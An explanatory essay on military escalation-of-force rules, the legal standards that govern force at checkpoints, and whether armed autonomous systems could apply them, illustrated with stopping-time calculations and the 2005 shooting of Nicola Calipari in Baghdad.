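# Escalation rules and discretion for autonomous agents acting among civilians

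## What escalation rules are and what they assume

Escalation rules order soldiers and police working among civilians to warn first, increase force in steps, and hold fire when they can. In a standard case, a car approaches a military checkpoint at dusk and does not slow down. The driver may be carrying a bomb, or he may be tired, lost, or unaware of the checkpoint. These possibilities look much the same to the soldiers, and one of them has seconds to decide whether to shout, fire a warning shot, fire at the car, or let it keep coming.

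Armies are now buying machines that could take over some or all of that decision. But officers and lawyers wrote the rules for human soldiers, and left much of what they needed from those soldiers unwritten.

### Who writes the rules, and why

Rules of engagement are orders from a military authority about when, where, against whom and how its forces may use force. Real ones are generally secret, which makes them hard to discuss outside the army that issued them. To address this, the *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) offers an unclassified menu of model rules that planners in any country can adapt to a mission. Its four drafters were serving or retired officers from Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States.

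Such rules reflect law, policy and military purpose. Law sets the outer limit. A government or a senior commander may set stricter limits but cannot authorise what the law forbids. They may, for instance, forbid any attack that would foreseeably harm civilians, although the law of armed conflict allows some incidental harm if it is not excessive. The rules also serve military purposes. One is to reduce the risk that troops provoke an opponent into firing in what he takes to be self-defence, which the *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a reference for US military lawyers, mentions. Commanders also use the rules to grant or withhold particular weapons.

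Operations staff usually draft the rules with help from a legal adviser, and a national authority or the governing body of an organisation such as the UN approves them. Under the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's standing rules of 2005, the Secretary of Defense approves the rules, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs issues them, and commanders at every level add rules for their own missions. Under the Sanremo scheme, a commander may tighten the rules he receives but may not let his troops exceed them.

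The soldier at the barrier sees little of this, but he may get a card. Under Cole and colleagues' model card for armed conflict, he must give a warning before firing in self-defence if there is time, and the card has a space for the words to shout. If he fires, he must fire only aimed shots, use no more force than needed to neutralise the threat, and take all reasonable precautions not to injure anyone else.

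Policy can change much faster than law. In March 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised "no stupid rules of engagement" in the war with Iran (Defense News, *Hegseth, Caine lay out Iran goals*, 2026). Human Rights Watch replied the same day that such talk can sound like contempt for the legal limits that protect civilians, according to *Hegseth’s 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* (2026). Rules also change during a mission, since commanders are supposed to review them continuously as the threat changes, and any person or machine applying the rules has to keep up.

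Drafters also disagree about what a commander may do when no rule covers a measure. Under the Sanremo scheme, he must assume that he has no authority to take it, except in self-defence. American commanders may generally use any weapon or tactic that their superiors have not restricted or reserved. Soldiers learn their own army's default in training and probably never think about it again, but a programmer would have to choose one for an autonomous agent.

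### How the terms fit together at the barrier

Whichever body of law governs the encounter, troops may open fire on the car based on either the status or the conduct of the people in it. If the authorities have declared an armed group hostile, troops may attack its members because of their status, without waiting for them to do anything, unless they are surrendering or too badly hurt to fight. To do so, a soldier needs positive identification, meaning reasonable certainty that the target is a legitimate military one. At a checkpoint, conduct is usually what matters, because nobody knows who is in the car.

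A hostile act is an attack or other use of force that is under way. Hostile intent is the threat of an imminent attack, which a soldier infers from what a person does before any attack begins. If a car is carrying a bomb, a soldier who waits for a hostile act has waited too long, so the decision to use force depends almost entirely on hostile intent. Cole and colleagues require a reasonable belief, based on all the facts known at the time, that the other side has both the capability and the intention to attack. The American definition is broader than a lay reader might expect, because "imminent" does not have to mean immediate.

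Escalation of force, or graduated response, is a sequence of actions that starts with signals and other non-lethal measures and may end in deadly fire. Cole and colleagues list the usual options in order of harm:

- simply being present
- spoken and visual warnings, including the display of a weapon
- soft physical pressure, then hard
- non-lethal weapons such as batons
- firearms

The soldier chooses the least harmful of these options that will work in each situation. He does not have to try them in order, and he may skip the shout if there is no time for it. Mission rules can also remove an option altogether; some forbid warning shots.

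The steps allow time in which the need for deadly force may disappear, and they help to show what the driver intends. A driver who brakes at the shout is probably not hostile. If the driver keeps coming, troops may count that as evidence of hostile intent, although a driver who never heard the shout would do the same.

Escalation steps belong to the rules of engagement, and generally neither takes away the right of self-defence. A soldier who sees a gun come out of a car window does not have to work through the steps first. How far soldiers must try peaceful means before using force in self-defence depends on the country. In the Sanremo version, they may use force only when peaceful alternatives have run out, do not exist or look insufficient. American forces should try to calm the situation if time and circumstances permit, but the *Operational Law Handbook* adds that "de-escalation is not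 required". Countries also differ on who may limit the right. An American unit commander may restrict self-defence by the unit's individual members while keeping his own right to defend the unit as a whole. Some other states let higher authority restrict unit self-defence too.

Discretion is the freedom to use less force than the rules allow, or none. Permission to use deadly force includes permission for every lesser degree the law allows, and Cole and colleagues leave the choice between them to "command judgment". So a soldier who could lawfully fire at the car may step behind a concrete block and let it pass. This freedom may also have a lower limit. American doctrine obliges the commander to defend the unit, while some other countries refer only to a right to do so, and an obligation is harder to waive than a right once he has concluded that the driver means to attack.

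### Which machines, and how much they decide

The machines in question are armed ground robots, sentry guns (weapons fixed at a post and fitted with sensors), drones, and the software that directs any of these. Most public evidence is about drones, but ground machines are on order. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that a day later the acting Secretary of the Army told the service to speed up its fielding of autonomous combat vehicles, among other systems, by fiscal year 2028. The buyers presumably intend these vehicles for battle, but a commander could also station an armed one beside a barrier.

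Software is the least visible member of the group and perhaps the most important. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the programs that merge sensor feeds, pick targets and decide when to strike should be treated as a weapon system in their own right. American targeting doctrine has begun to move in that direction. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*, an April 2026 revision anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas humans now initiate them.

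The machine's degree of autonomy matters more here than its appearance. Outlook India distinguishes three degrees, all easy to picture at the checkpoint.

Under remote control, a soldier elsewhere watches the car through a camera and fires the gun himself. Software may steer the robot or help him make out objects on the screen. With machine advice, the system tracks the car, estimates how dangerous it is and recommends a step, and a person decides whether to take it. The International Committee of the Red Cross roughly defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once someone has switched it on, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Such a system compares what its sensors pick up (heat, shape, movement, speed) with a stored target profile. The definition doesn't require sophisticated AI. At a checkpoint, the profile might be as crude as any vehicle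 that crosses a certain line above a certain speed.

States are negotiating over a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons but have not agreed on a definition of them. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the Pentagon's categories depend mainly on the human operator's role rather than on how advanced the technology is. Those categories may change, since a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of the directive that contains them. The principle seems right, but it has the odd consequence that one machine can fall into different categories on different days. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril. The drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, but Anduril has marketed it with an operator "on the loop", who supervises and can step in.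 The company's chief executive said in 2023 that, in field use, an operator still made the final decision on every target. Switching the drone between these arrangements takes only a change of settings or orders.

The line is also unclear within a single strike. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, and killed three civilians. According to Outlook India's summary of a New York Times investigation, human operators sent the drone towards the station, and software on board then appears to have picked the precise target, probably the propane tanks. The finding is based on wreckage and accounts from Ukrainian officials and experts, and Russia has not publicly confirmed it. If it is right, the operators left the precise target to the software, much as a commander who sets a sentry gun to watch a road overnight leaves the gun to select which car to fire at.

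### What the drafters took for granted

The law and the orders still place duties on people, not on weapons. Under the policy that the US Department of Defense reissued in January 2023, the persons who authorise, direct or operate an autonomous weapon have the duty to follow the rules of engagement. That is sensible as law, but it leaves open whether the machine at the barrier can do what the rules require. The drafters had no reason to list the abilities needed to apply their rules, since everyone who might apply them was human and had roughly the same abilities. Their wording implies at least five, none of which can be taken for granted once a machine takes over some of the work.

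1. Can it read a scene in context? Cole and colleagues ask forces to use their best judgement, together with intelligence, political factors and whatever else they know about the area, and they warn that no checklist will settle hostile intent. A soldier who has stood at the same barrier for a month may know that the baker drives home at this hour with one headlight out. It is unclear how a machine would come to know this, or know that it mattered.

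2. Can it speak, and will the driver understand? The model warning on land is a shout: stop or I will fire. It works only if the driver hears it, knows the language, and grasps that the thing shouting has the authority to stop him and the means to shoot. Because an ignored warning can count against the driver, a fault in the loudspeaker could end up as evidence about his intentions.

3. Does it matter that the one who decides is in no danger? Individual self-defence is a person's right to protect himself and, in some countries, others. The soldier at the barrier has his own life at stake, which gives him the right to fire and also a reason to fire too soon. This assumption comes under strain well before full autonomy, because a remote operator is human and perfectly safe. If the car can reach only a robot, can the robot wait longer? And if there are soldiers asleep in a hut behind it, whose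 self-defence is it exercising?

4. Can it choose restraint? The rules say "may" far more often than "must", and they rely on someone who has permission to fire and declines to use it, sometimes for a reason that no drafter foresaw. An engineer can certainly build a machine that fires less often. Whether that is the same thing as discretion, and whether the driver has any cause to care about the difference, is harder to say.

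5. Can anyone hold it to account? A soldier who uses a harsher option where a milder one could reasonably have worked may face legal consequences personally, and he knows this while he is aiming. If a sentry gun makes the same mistake, the consequences might fall on the operator, on the commander who posted it there, on the company that wrote the software, or on nobody.

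## Deciding which legal standard governs the encounter

Two bodies of law can govern what the soldiers do about the car, and they set very different conditions for shooting. The conduct-of-hostilities standard comes from international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. It applies only during an armed conflict, and only to force connected to that conflict. The law-enforcement standard comes mainly from human rights law, which applies in peacetime and, in the view of most lawyers, during wars too. Being a soldier or a police officer doesn't determine which standard applies, because soldiers sometimes do police work, such as controlling a riot, and police officers sometimes end up fighting in a war.

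*The Use of Force in Armed Conflicts* (Gaggioli, 2013) compares the two standards and records how 22 practitioners and academics applied them to five cases at an International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) meeting in Geneva in January 2012. The experts did not speak for the ICRC or their governments, so their majority views are informed opinion with no binding force.

### What each standard requires

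Under the conduct-of-hostilities standard, the law presumes that force against a lawful target is necessary. Lawful targets include members of the armed forces, fighters in an organised armed group, and civilians for as long as they take a direct part in the fighting. Because a fighter can be targeted for his status alone, soldiers may shoot him without trying anything milder first. The ICRC would add a narrow exception under which soldiers should not kill a fighter they could clearly capture at no extra risk to themselves. The experts disagreed on whether the law contains that exception.

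Under the law-enforcement standard, force is a last resort and deadly force is only for protecting life. Officers must try to arrest a suspect, use the least force that will work, and escalate by steps unless that is impossible. In 1982, the UN Human Rights Committee found that Colombia had violated the right to life when police lay in wait at a house in Bogotá and killed unarmed people they suspected of being guerrillas. The Committee objected, among other things, that the police had given no warning and no chance to surrender.

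Both standards also require proportionality, but they define it differently. In the conduct of hostilities, an attack is disproportionate if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Harm to the targeted fighter does not count. In law enforcement, officers compare the danger a person poses with the harm they would do to him and to bystanders. If he is not about to kill or seriously injure anyone, deadly force is disproportionate even if nothing else would stop him.

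Suppose a fighter is driving with his two children in the back. Under the first test, the soldiers weigh the children's likely deaths against the military value of stopping him, but do not count his own life. Under the second, they count his life too and disregard the military value of killing him. An engineer who wrote a single proportionality test for both situations would get at least one of them wrong.

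The duty to take precautions differs in a similar way. Soldiers in combat must take constant care to spare civilians, while police must plan their operations to avoid using force on anyone.

Some governments, including those of the United States and Israel, have disputed that human rights treaties bind their forces abroad. For those forces, the law-enforcement standard may apply only as policy, through their rules of engagement.

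### How the experts decided the five cases

All five cases take place during a war between a government and an organised armed group. In the first, the army wants to act against a fighter who is asleep at home with his family in an area that the government controls. A small majority of the experts held that the conduct-of-hostilities standard governs, because the law lets soldiers attack fighters at any time and a rule made specially for war displaces the general one. The minority answered that every fact except his membership of the armed group pointed towards policing, since he was asleep and isolated, and arresting him was feasible. Most of the majority added that a reasonable commander would probably try to capture him anyway, for the intelligence he might provide and to keep the population's support.

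The ICRC also asked whether the place, the army's degree of control or the level of violence should decide which standard applies. Most experts said no. They asked who would draw the boundary of a "conflict zone", and whether fighters would then operate from outside it. An army might also control a house but not the village around it. Most experts relied instead on the person's status, function or conduct. This is awkward for machine designers, because a boundary on a map is easy to program, but sensors cannot detect status, function or conduct as directly.

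In the second case, fighters with rifles hide in a crowd that is throwing rocks at soldiers. Nearly all the experts would apply both standards at once, so soldiers may target the fighters as fighters but must treat the rioters as a police matter. Several doubted that soldiers could do this in practice and suggested escalating step by step towards the whole crowd.

The third case involves an armed criminal gang that finances the fighters and operates near them. Again the experts would apply the two standards side by side, and most agreed that paying for a war does not make someone a lawful target. Some NATO commanders in Afghanistan had wanted to treat drug lords as targets because they helped pay for the war. Many of the countries contributing troops objected, and the operations became law enforcement.

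The fourth case concerns captured fighters who riot or try to escape. The experts agreed that guards must escalate in steps, but they disagreed about when an escape is complete. Some thought a prisoner becomes a target again once he is outside the camp, and others thought this happens only when he has rejoined his own side. The standard that applies to a man hiding in the nearby woods depends on which view is right.

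The fifth case is almost the same as the car at dusk. A suspicious car approaches a clearly marked checkpoint at high speed and does not stop when ordered. If the soldiers know that the driver is a fighter, the conduct-of-hostilities standard applies. If they know that he is a civilian taking no part in the fighting, the law-enforcement standard applies. Nobody at the meeting questioned either answer. The experts also broadly agreed that soldiers who don't know the driver's status must escalate by steps, but they gave three different legal reasons.

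- Many derived the duty from humanitarian law. In case of doubt, a person counts as a civilian, and attackers must do everything feasible to verify their target. A warning is one way of verifying.
- Others derived it from the law-enforcement standard. While the doubt lasts the driver counts as a civilian, and in their view humanitarian law has no rule that permits force against civilians.
- A third view placed it in self-defence, as each country's rules of engagement define it.

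The choice between these views affects what the soldiers may do. On the first view, they may take the same steps under either standard. On the second, the conduct-of-hostilities standard allows them no force against a driver they are unsure about, whereas the law-enforcement standard allows some force to make him stop, even if they know he is a civilian. So the conduct-of-hostilities standard, despite its reputation as the more permissive one, could be the more restrictive at a checkpoint.

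### The same car with three different drivers

In the first case, an informant has identified the driver as a fighter. The soldiers may fire at once, provided they do not expect excessive harm to passengers or anyone nearby. It makes no legal difference whether he is carrying a bomb or driving home. Even the experts who wanted to arrest the sleeping fighter did not object here. Mission rules may still require a warning.

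If nobody knows who he is, the soldiers must signal, warn and escalate as far as time permits. They may use deadly force if they reasonably believe that he poses an imminent threat to life. How they infer whether he poses such a threat is a separate problem.

Finally, suppose a soldier recognises the car and knows its driver is a local civilian who panics at roadblocks. The soldiers may still use some force to stop him, but they may not kill him for disobeying. If he is about to run someone down, even without meaning to, they may shoot to save that person's life.

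Richard Gross, a former chief legal adviser to the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, told the Geneva meeting that cars in Afghanistan and Iraq often sped up as they approached checkpoints. Some of the drivers appeared to be civilians who feared arrest for drug trafficking or other crimes.

In all three versions, a camera at the barrier would record the same car approaching at the same speed and failing to brake. The permitted response changes because the soldiers know something the recording does not show. A machine can apply the right standard only if someone gives it that knowledge or if it can reliably detect that the knowledge is missing.

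### Whether the police rules leave room for a machine

The main international guidance on police force is the UN Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials, which a UN congress on crime adopted in 1990. The Principles are not binding, but human rights bodies use them to interpret the right to life. Officers may use firearms against people only in a few situations, chiefly to defend themselves or others against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and only when less extreme means are insufficient. They may kill intentionally only when that is strictly unavoidable to protect life. The Principles also call for training in persuasion, negotiation and mediation, and for equipment that gives officers alternatives to firearms.

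Amnesty International's *Autonomous Weapons Systems in Law Enforcement* (2024) argues that only a human can make the decision to use force, whether lethal or less lethal. An officer has to keep reassessing whether force is still needed. The report argues that a machine with fixed responses cannot do this, and that a machine that adapts to subtle cues is too unpredictable to be under meaningful human control. This seems to overlook software that adapts within limits an engineer has set and tested. The argument is more persuasive for machines meant to read fear or changes of mood, because no one can list the relevant cues in advance.

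Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, goes through the legal tests one by one. A machine might misread tone of voice or facial expression and see a threat to life where there is none. It would lack the judgement to match the level of force to an unforeseen situation. It could not talk someone down, so it could not ensure that deadly force was a last resort. People might also behave differently in front of a robot, perhaps showing fear that it mistakes for a threat. At the barrier, the machine's presence would then have helped to produce the evidence against the driver.

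Most of these are predictions about engineering that better machines could weaken, and the report hedges them with phrases such as "at least at this point". Its argument from dignity does not depend on performance, so a lower error rate would not answer it. The report argues that a machine that is not alive cannot understand the value of the life it takes, and that it reduces its target to data points. This will not persuade someone who cares only about the number of wrongful deaths.

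Human Rights Watch quotes two positions taken by the UN Human Rights Committee. In 2019 the committee said that states should not develop or operate autonomous weapons lacking human compassion and judgement unless it is established that their use conforms with the right to life. In 2020 it went further for one setting, saying that police must never use fully autonomous lethal weapons at demonstrations.

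Brehm (2017), in *Defending the Boundary*, a study for the Geneva Academy of International Humanitarian Law and Human Rights, explains why humanitarian law leaves more room for autonomy than human rights law does. Where humanitarian law lets soldiers attack people as members of a category, an autonomous weapon may have some lawful use. Human rights law requires a decision about the individual, which leaves extremely little room for autonomy. She concludes that outside the conduct of hostilities, a person must be continuously and personally engaged in every use of force. In the conduct of hostilities, people must still control each attack and limit it in space and time, so that they can recognise a change in circumstances and react.

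The case for police robots is more modest than the case against autonomous ones, and the two are largely compatible. In *Regulating Police Robots*, Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari point out that remote control keeps officers out of danger and that robots can get to places people can't easily reach. In 2016, the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department used a robot to disarm a barricaded hostage-taker. That same year, after negotiations broke down, Dallas police killed an active shooter with explosives attached to a bomb-disposal robot. In 2022, San Francisco approved a proposal for robots equipped to use force, then reversed the decision after a public backlash.

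The Dallas and San Francisco cases are of limited use for understanding autonomy, because bomb-disposal robots are largely remote-controlled and the San Francisco dispute was about whether officers could use a robot to deliver deadly force. A remote operator can meet Amnesty's condition that a human being decide. And if the car can hit only the robot, the operator has no ground under the law-enforcement standard to kill the driver. But remote control also lets police use deadly force without exposing an officer to danger, as they did in Dallas.

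### When the standard changes during the encounter

The army could try to settle the legal question in advance so that the machine does not have to. Colombia did something like this for its soldiers in a 2009 operational law manual. They may attack military objectives as such under "red card" rules, but follow law-enforcement procedures and escalate by steps under "blue card" rules. A battalion commander decides which card applies after consulting legal advisers. The card is regularly red in jungle areas where only fighters are present, but it may be blue, even against fighters, in populated areas or where the enemy is weak.

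A machine could easily have two such settings, and a person would remain responsible for choosing between them. But Gaggioli notes that the cards are written as if only one standard applies at a time. Both apply in a riot with fighters in the crowd, or in a car carrying a fighter and his civilian cousin. Which standard applies depends on the person, so a single setting for the whole machine cannot represent these situations properly.

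The standard can also change faster than a battalion commander can react. A riot can turn into a firefight, or a fighter can drop his rifle and raise his hands. At the checkpoint, an informant's message may arrive while the car is still moving, or a soldier may suddenly recognise the driver and call out his name. The machine has to receive this information, link it to the right person, and stop whatever response it had begun. Brehm places the duty on people, who must exercise enough control to determine in time which rules apply and adapt the operation. If the machine acts before they can do that, they have not met the duty, even if it happens to apply the right rules.

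A robot's weapons may also suit only one legal standard. Police may lawfully use tear gas and expanding bullets, but both are prohibited in the conduct of hostilities. A robot loaded for crowd control could therefore be carrying unlawful weapons once it was in a battle, and changing its software would not fix that. A robot that carries only a machine gun is ill-equipped for policing because it has nothing to use between a warning and deadly fire.

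If a machine stays in combat mode when it should be policing, it may unlawfully kill someone it should have warned or arrested, such as a driver at a traffic stop. If it stays in police mode when a real attack begins, it may respond too slowly, and soldiers may die.

### Defaulting to the stricter standard

This asymmetry suggests that the machine should treat everyone under the law-enforcement standard until a person tells it otherwise. Some experts at the Geneva meeting took similar positions for human forces, including that when both standards could apply, the one likely to cause the least loss of life should prevail. The default would not leave soldiers defenceless, because the law-enforcement standard also permits deadly force against an imminent threat to life.

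Armies have worked under stricter limits than the law imposes. In 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, issued a directive that in many cases required troops under fire from a building to withdraw or use small arms instead of calling in an air strike. Gross, who had been the force's lawyer, said that the directive significantly reduced civilian casualties, although others complained that it restricted soldiers too much. The summary of his talk gives no figures, so his account is encouraging but doesn't prove the effect. Soldiers also usually have more time to decide whether to call in an air strike on a building than whether to fire on a car at a barrier.

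The default has several drawbacks. A known fighter who threatens nobody at that moment may get away and attack later. Soldiers who must try to arrest him have to go near a car that may contain a bomb, although a remotely controlled robot could reduce the risk. The army also has to buy less-lethal equipment, which is expensive and often heavy, and train soldiers to use it. Colombian soldiers, who often carried only a rifle, disliked spending most of their time under blue-card rules and thought the work belonged to the police. Human rights bodies also generally expect an effective investigation after a killing, whereas humanitarian law requires one in a much narrower range of cases.

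The default would also need careful wording, because the law enforcement standard may not always be the stricter one. Some experts rejected any use of force in doubtful cases under the conduct-of-hostilities standard. If they are right, a designer would have to compare the two standards for each proposed measure and apply whichever permits less.

The largest difficulty with defaulting to the law-enforcement standard is that the critics say a machine cannot meet it. The machine no longer has to decide which law applies, but it must judge an individual threat, choose the least harmful response and keep open the possibility of arrest. On Brehm's account, autonomous force has almost no lawful scope under this standard, though it has some under the conduct-of-hostilities standard. The default therefore makes most sense if the machine may signal, warn and record by itself while a person decides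 on any force. A person should also decide whether to move to the conduct-of-hostilities standard.

For an armed autonomous system, this comes close to a ban on firing by itself at a checkpoint. The system would have to wait for a human answer while the car kept coming, and a late answer would put the people behind the barrier at risk. The army can reduce that risk by building the checkpoint so that cars have to slow down well before they reach anyone. Some of the experts in Geneva said that, for human soldiers too, how a checkpoint is set up is crucial to minimizing deadly force.

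## Setting the steps, the trigger points and the time available

A checkpoint commander has to plan the sequence of steps before any car arrives. He decides what drivers will see and hear, picks the points on the road where his soldiers will act, and tells each soldier what to do at each point. If he puts those points in the wrong place, the soldiers can take every step correctly and still shoot a driver who had no chance to stop.

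### The sequence at the barrier

The table gives a typical sequence. Armies and missions differ, mostly over who may order the last three steps.

| Step | What it should achieve | Who usually orders it | When troops may skip it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs and barriers | Slow every car and tell drivers what is ahead | The commander who sites the checkpoint | When they block a road in a hurry and have none with them |
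| Visual and sound signals (flags, hand-held signs, sirens, loudspeakers) | Get the driver's attention and tell him to stop | Any guard, under standing instructions | When an attack has begun |
| Lights or lasers | Reach a driver at night or out of earshot | The guard who holds the lamp | In daylight, or when glare could cause a crash |
| Non-lethal means (spike strips, nets, wire) | Stop the car even if the driver has understood nothing | The checkpoint commander, who must have them in place beforehand | When the car is already past them |
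| Warning shots | Give a last signal that nobody could take for a traffic light | The gunner, if mission rules allow | When rules forbid them, bystanders are in the way or time is short |
| Disabling fire | Stop the car by hitting its engine or tyres | The gunner or his commander, under mission rules | When it could not stop the car in time |
| Deadly fire | End an imminent threat to life | The individual soldier in self-defence, otherwise whoever the rules name | Whenever a lesser step will do |

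The first step is the only one that needs no judgement about a particular driver. US Army investigators described the usual materials in their report on the death of Nicola Calipari, an Italian intelligence officer whom American soldiers shot in Baghdad in March 2005. Barrels of sand or water and concrete blocks slow cars and steer them into a lane, coils of wire control movement around the checkpoint, and signs give the speed limit in English and the local language (copy posted by the Italian blog Grillotalpa, 2005).

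Troops can tell a driver to stop with a sign or a loudspeaker, but a lamp or a laser shows him only that somebody is pointing a light at him. He has to work out that he should stop, so troops do better to pair the light with a sign that it illuminates.

Some mission rules forbid warning shots, for good reasons. In a town, the bullets may land in someone's home. Other soldiers may think they are under attack and start firing too. The driver being warned may hear gunfire without knowing where it comes from or that it has anything to do with him.

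Disabling fire aimed at a car's engine may kill the people inside, who sit only a metre or two behind it. A gunner firing a machine gun at a moving car in the dark cannot be sure of hitting only the engine. A commander should therefore allow disabling fire only where deadly fire would also be justified.

### Early warning, a clear instruction and clear triggers

The US Army's handbook on escalation of force requires a sequence like this to give drivers an early warning and a clear instruction, and to give soldiers clear triggers for each step. Its main advice is to gain time for the decision.

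A trigger is usually a line across the road that the soldiers know and the driver does not. At the Baghdad position where Calipari died, the lieutenant in charge and his sergeant chose an Alert Line level with the concrete abutment of an overpass and a Warning Line level with a light pole further up the ramp. Landmarks like these are easy to find in the dark, and a gunner who uses them doesn't have to estimate distances while a car is coming at him. But a line shows only where the car is, not how fast it is going, and a fast car leaves him much less time after crossing it.

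Gaining time has drawbacks. Barrels, signs and wire take time to lay out, and soldiers who stay in one place become a target. The captain responsible for the Baghdad position worried that staying there more than 15 minutes would expose his men to attack. He expected them to be gone by then, so they had little reason to build anything elaborate. A bomber can also see a conspicuous checkpoint from a distance and take another road. That may be fine if the soldiers only want to protect the barrier, but it is a failure if they want to catch him.

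### An illustrative time budget

Suppose the trigger line is 100 m in front of the barrier. The driver takes 2 seconds to react to a warning and then brakes at 6 m/s², which is firm braking on a dry road. These numbers are illustrative, and a real checkpoint would need its own.

At 50 km/h the car travels about 28 m while the driver reacts and another 16 m while he brakes, so he needs about 44 m to stop. That leaves 56 m, which the car covers in about 4 seconds. In that time the guard must notice the car, decide that it needs a warning and give one.

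At 80 km/h the car needs about 86 m to stop. That leaves the guard 14 m, or about 0.65 seconds, which is barely enough time to notice anything.

In general, the guard's time is D/v − r − v/(2a), where D is the distance from the line to the barrier, v the car's speed in metres per second, r the driver's reaction time and a the car's deceleration. A faster car leaves the guard less time because it reaches the barrier sooner and takes longer to stop. Above about 89 km/h in this example, even an instant warning at the line would come too late.

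The table shows the seconds available to the guard for three positions of the line.

| Distance of the line from the barrier | Car at 30 km/h | Car at 50 km/h | Car at 80 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 9.3 s | 4.0 s | 0.65 s |
| 150 m | 15.3 s | 7.6 s | 2.9 s |
| 200 m | 21.3 s | 11.2 s | 5.1 s |

Moving the line back by 50 m gains a little over 2 seconds against a car at 80 km/h. Concrete blocks that slow the car to 50 km/h before it reaches the line gain more than 3 seconds without moving the line. To gain as much time against a car still doing 80 km/h, the commander would have to put the line about 175 m out, and many streets don't have 175 m of clear view.

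The example makes some optimistic assumptions. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s², a driver at 80 km/h needs about 106 m to stop, so he cannot stop in time even if the guard warns him at the line. The calculation also assumes he can stop right at the barrier, but soldiers who fear a bomb will want him to stop well short of it. If they want 30 m of clearance, the guard has less than 2 seconds instead of 4 when the car is travelling at 50 km/h.

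The time available also limits how many steps anyone can use. A guard can't learn anything from a warning until the driver has had time to react, so two warnings in quick succession count as one. If the guard allows 2 seconds for the driver's reaction and 1 second to see whether the car is slowing, he needs at least 3 seconds between steps. At 80 km/h the car covers 67 m in that time. All seven steps would therefore need several hundred metres of road, and in practice the guard will have time for only two or three if the car is fast.

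### The shooting of Nicola Calipari

On the evening of 4 March 2005, seven American soldiers with two vehicles were blocking a ramp onto the Baghdad airport road so that a VIP convoy could use it safely. They had been there for over an hour because a headquarters had failed to pass on the convoy's movements. At about 8.50 pm a car approached the ramp. Calipari was in the car with Giuliana Sgrena, a journalist, and another Italian agent, who was driving. The two agents had just recovered Sgrena from kidnappers and did not know that the ramp was closed.

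Grillotalpa's *Verbale Calipari* (2005) reproduces the Army's account of the incident and gives distances that investigators measured a week later. The soldiers estimated the car's speed at about 50 mph (80 km/h), the same speed as the faster car in the worked example. The times below assume that the car's speed stayed constant.

| Point on the road | Distance from the gunner's vehicle | Time to reach him at 50 mph |
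|---|---|---|
| Where the gunner first saw the car | about 140 m | 6.3 s |
| Alert Line | 118.8 m | 5.3 s |
| Warning Line | 82.9 m | 3.7 s |
| Where the car stopped | 38.1 m | 1.7 s |

The gunner shone a spotlight at the car before it reached the Alert Line, and a second soldier put a green laser on the windscreen. The gunner also shouted, which the investigators called fruitless. When the car reached the Warning Line, he fired a burst of two to four rounds into the grass with his right hand while still holding the spotlight in his left. Then he dropped the light, took the gun in both hands and fired at the car, aiming to disable the engine. The car stopped no more than 7 seconds after it crossed the Alert Line.

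Under the worked example's assumptions, the car needed about 86 m to stop. The Alert Line left the soldiers about 1.5 seconds to act. The Warning Line was too close, because a driver who began to react there would have stopped level with the gunner's vehicle or just past it. The warning shots could therefore work only on a driver with unusually quick reactions. The gunner followed the sequence and fired at the car immediately after it crossed the Warning Line, so the last warning gave the driver almost no time to obey.

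Eleven bullets hit the car. Three struck the front bodywork, two went through the windscreen, and six hit the right-hand side, including the passenger windows. Calipari, who was in the back seat, died within minutes, and Sgrena was wounded. The investigators accepted that the gunner meant only to disable the car.

The investigators also found that the gunner had complied with the rules of engagement. DVIDS's *Investigation Finds Italian Officer's Death a 'Tragic Accident'* (2005), a release on the US military's media service, adds that they found no negligence and recommended no disciplinary action. Those findings may be fair to the gunner, but they also mean that rules can permit a sequence of steps that does not suit the road where it is used.

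These figures come from the American account, which rests largely on the soldiers' memories. All three vehicles had been moved before investigators could take measurements, so the investigators reconstructed the positions from photographs and witness statements. The figures are also hard to reconcile. The car stopped about 45 m beyond the Warning Line. Stopping there from 50 mph would take steady braking at about 5.6 m/s² from the line itself, but according to the report the driver kept his speed until bullets struck the car. Had he braked even one second after the line, he would have needed about 11 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres can deliver on a dry road, and this road was wet. So the car was probably slower than the soldiers thought, or he braked earlier than reported, or one of the distances is wrong.

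Three weeks later a radar operator timed ordinary traffic at the same spot, on a dry road. The average speed at the Alert Line was 44 mph in a sample of 27 vehicles and 46 mph in another of 30. By the start of the bend the averages had dropped to 24 and 26 mph, so drivers did slow down for the bend, but only after passing the Alert Line, where the soldiers' time to respond began. On these figures, the Italians' car was only a few miles an hour faster than normal for that stretch, though the soldiers remembered it as the fastest of the evening. The ramp also had three concrete barriers, but they were not set in the zigzag pattern that forces cars to weave.

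### Why drivers miss warnings

The driver's 2 seconds start when the driver understands the warning, but the time budget counts them from when the guard gives it. Some drivers never understand the warning.

Before the Italians arrived, the spotlight and laser had turned back between 15 and 30 vehicles, none of which got more than a few metres past the Alert Line. This suggests that bright light stops most drivers, although nobody designed it as a test and one failure is too few to give a rate. But many of those cars screeched to a halt, probably because their drivers had only just realised what the light was, and the investigators concluded that the system might not be the best one from a civilian's point of view.

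Glare is part of the problem. The spotlight meant to warn drivers about the roadblock was rated at three million candlepower. At night, a lamp that bright may prevent a driver from seeing the soldier, the vehicle or the barrier behind it. A laser on a wet windscreen may look like a smear of green.

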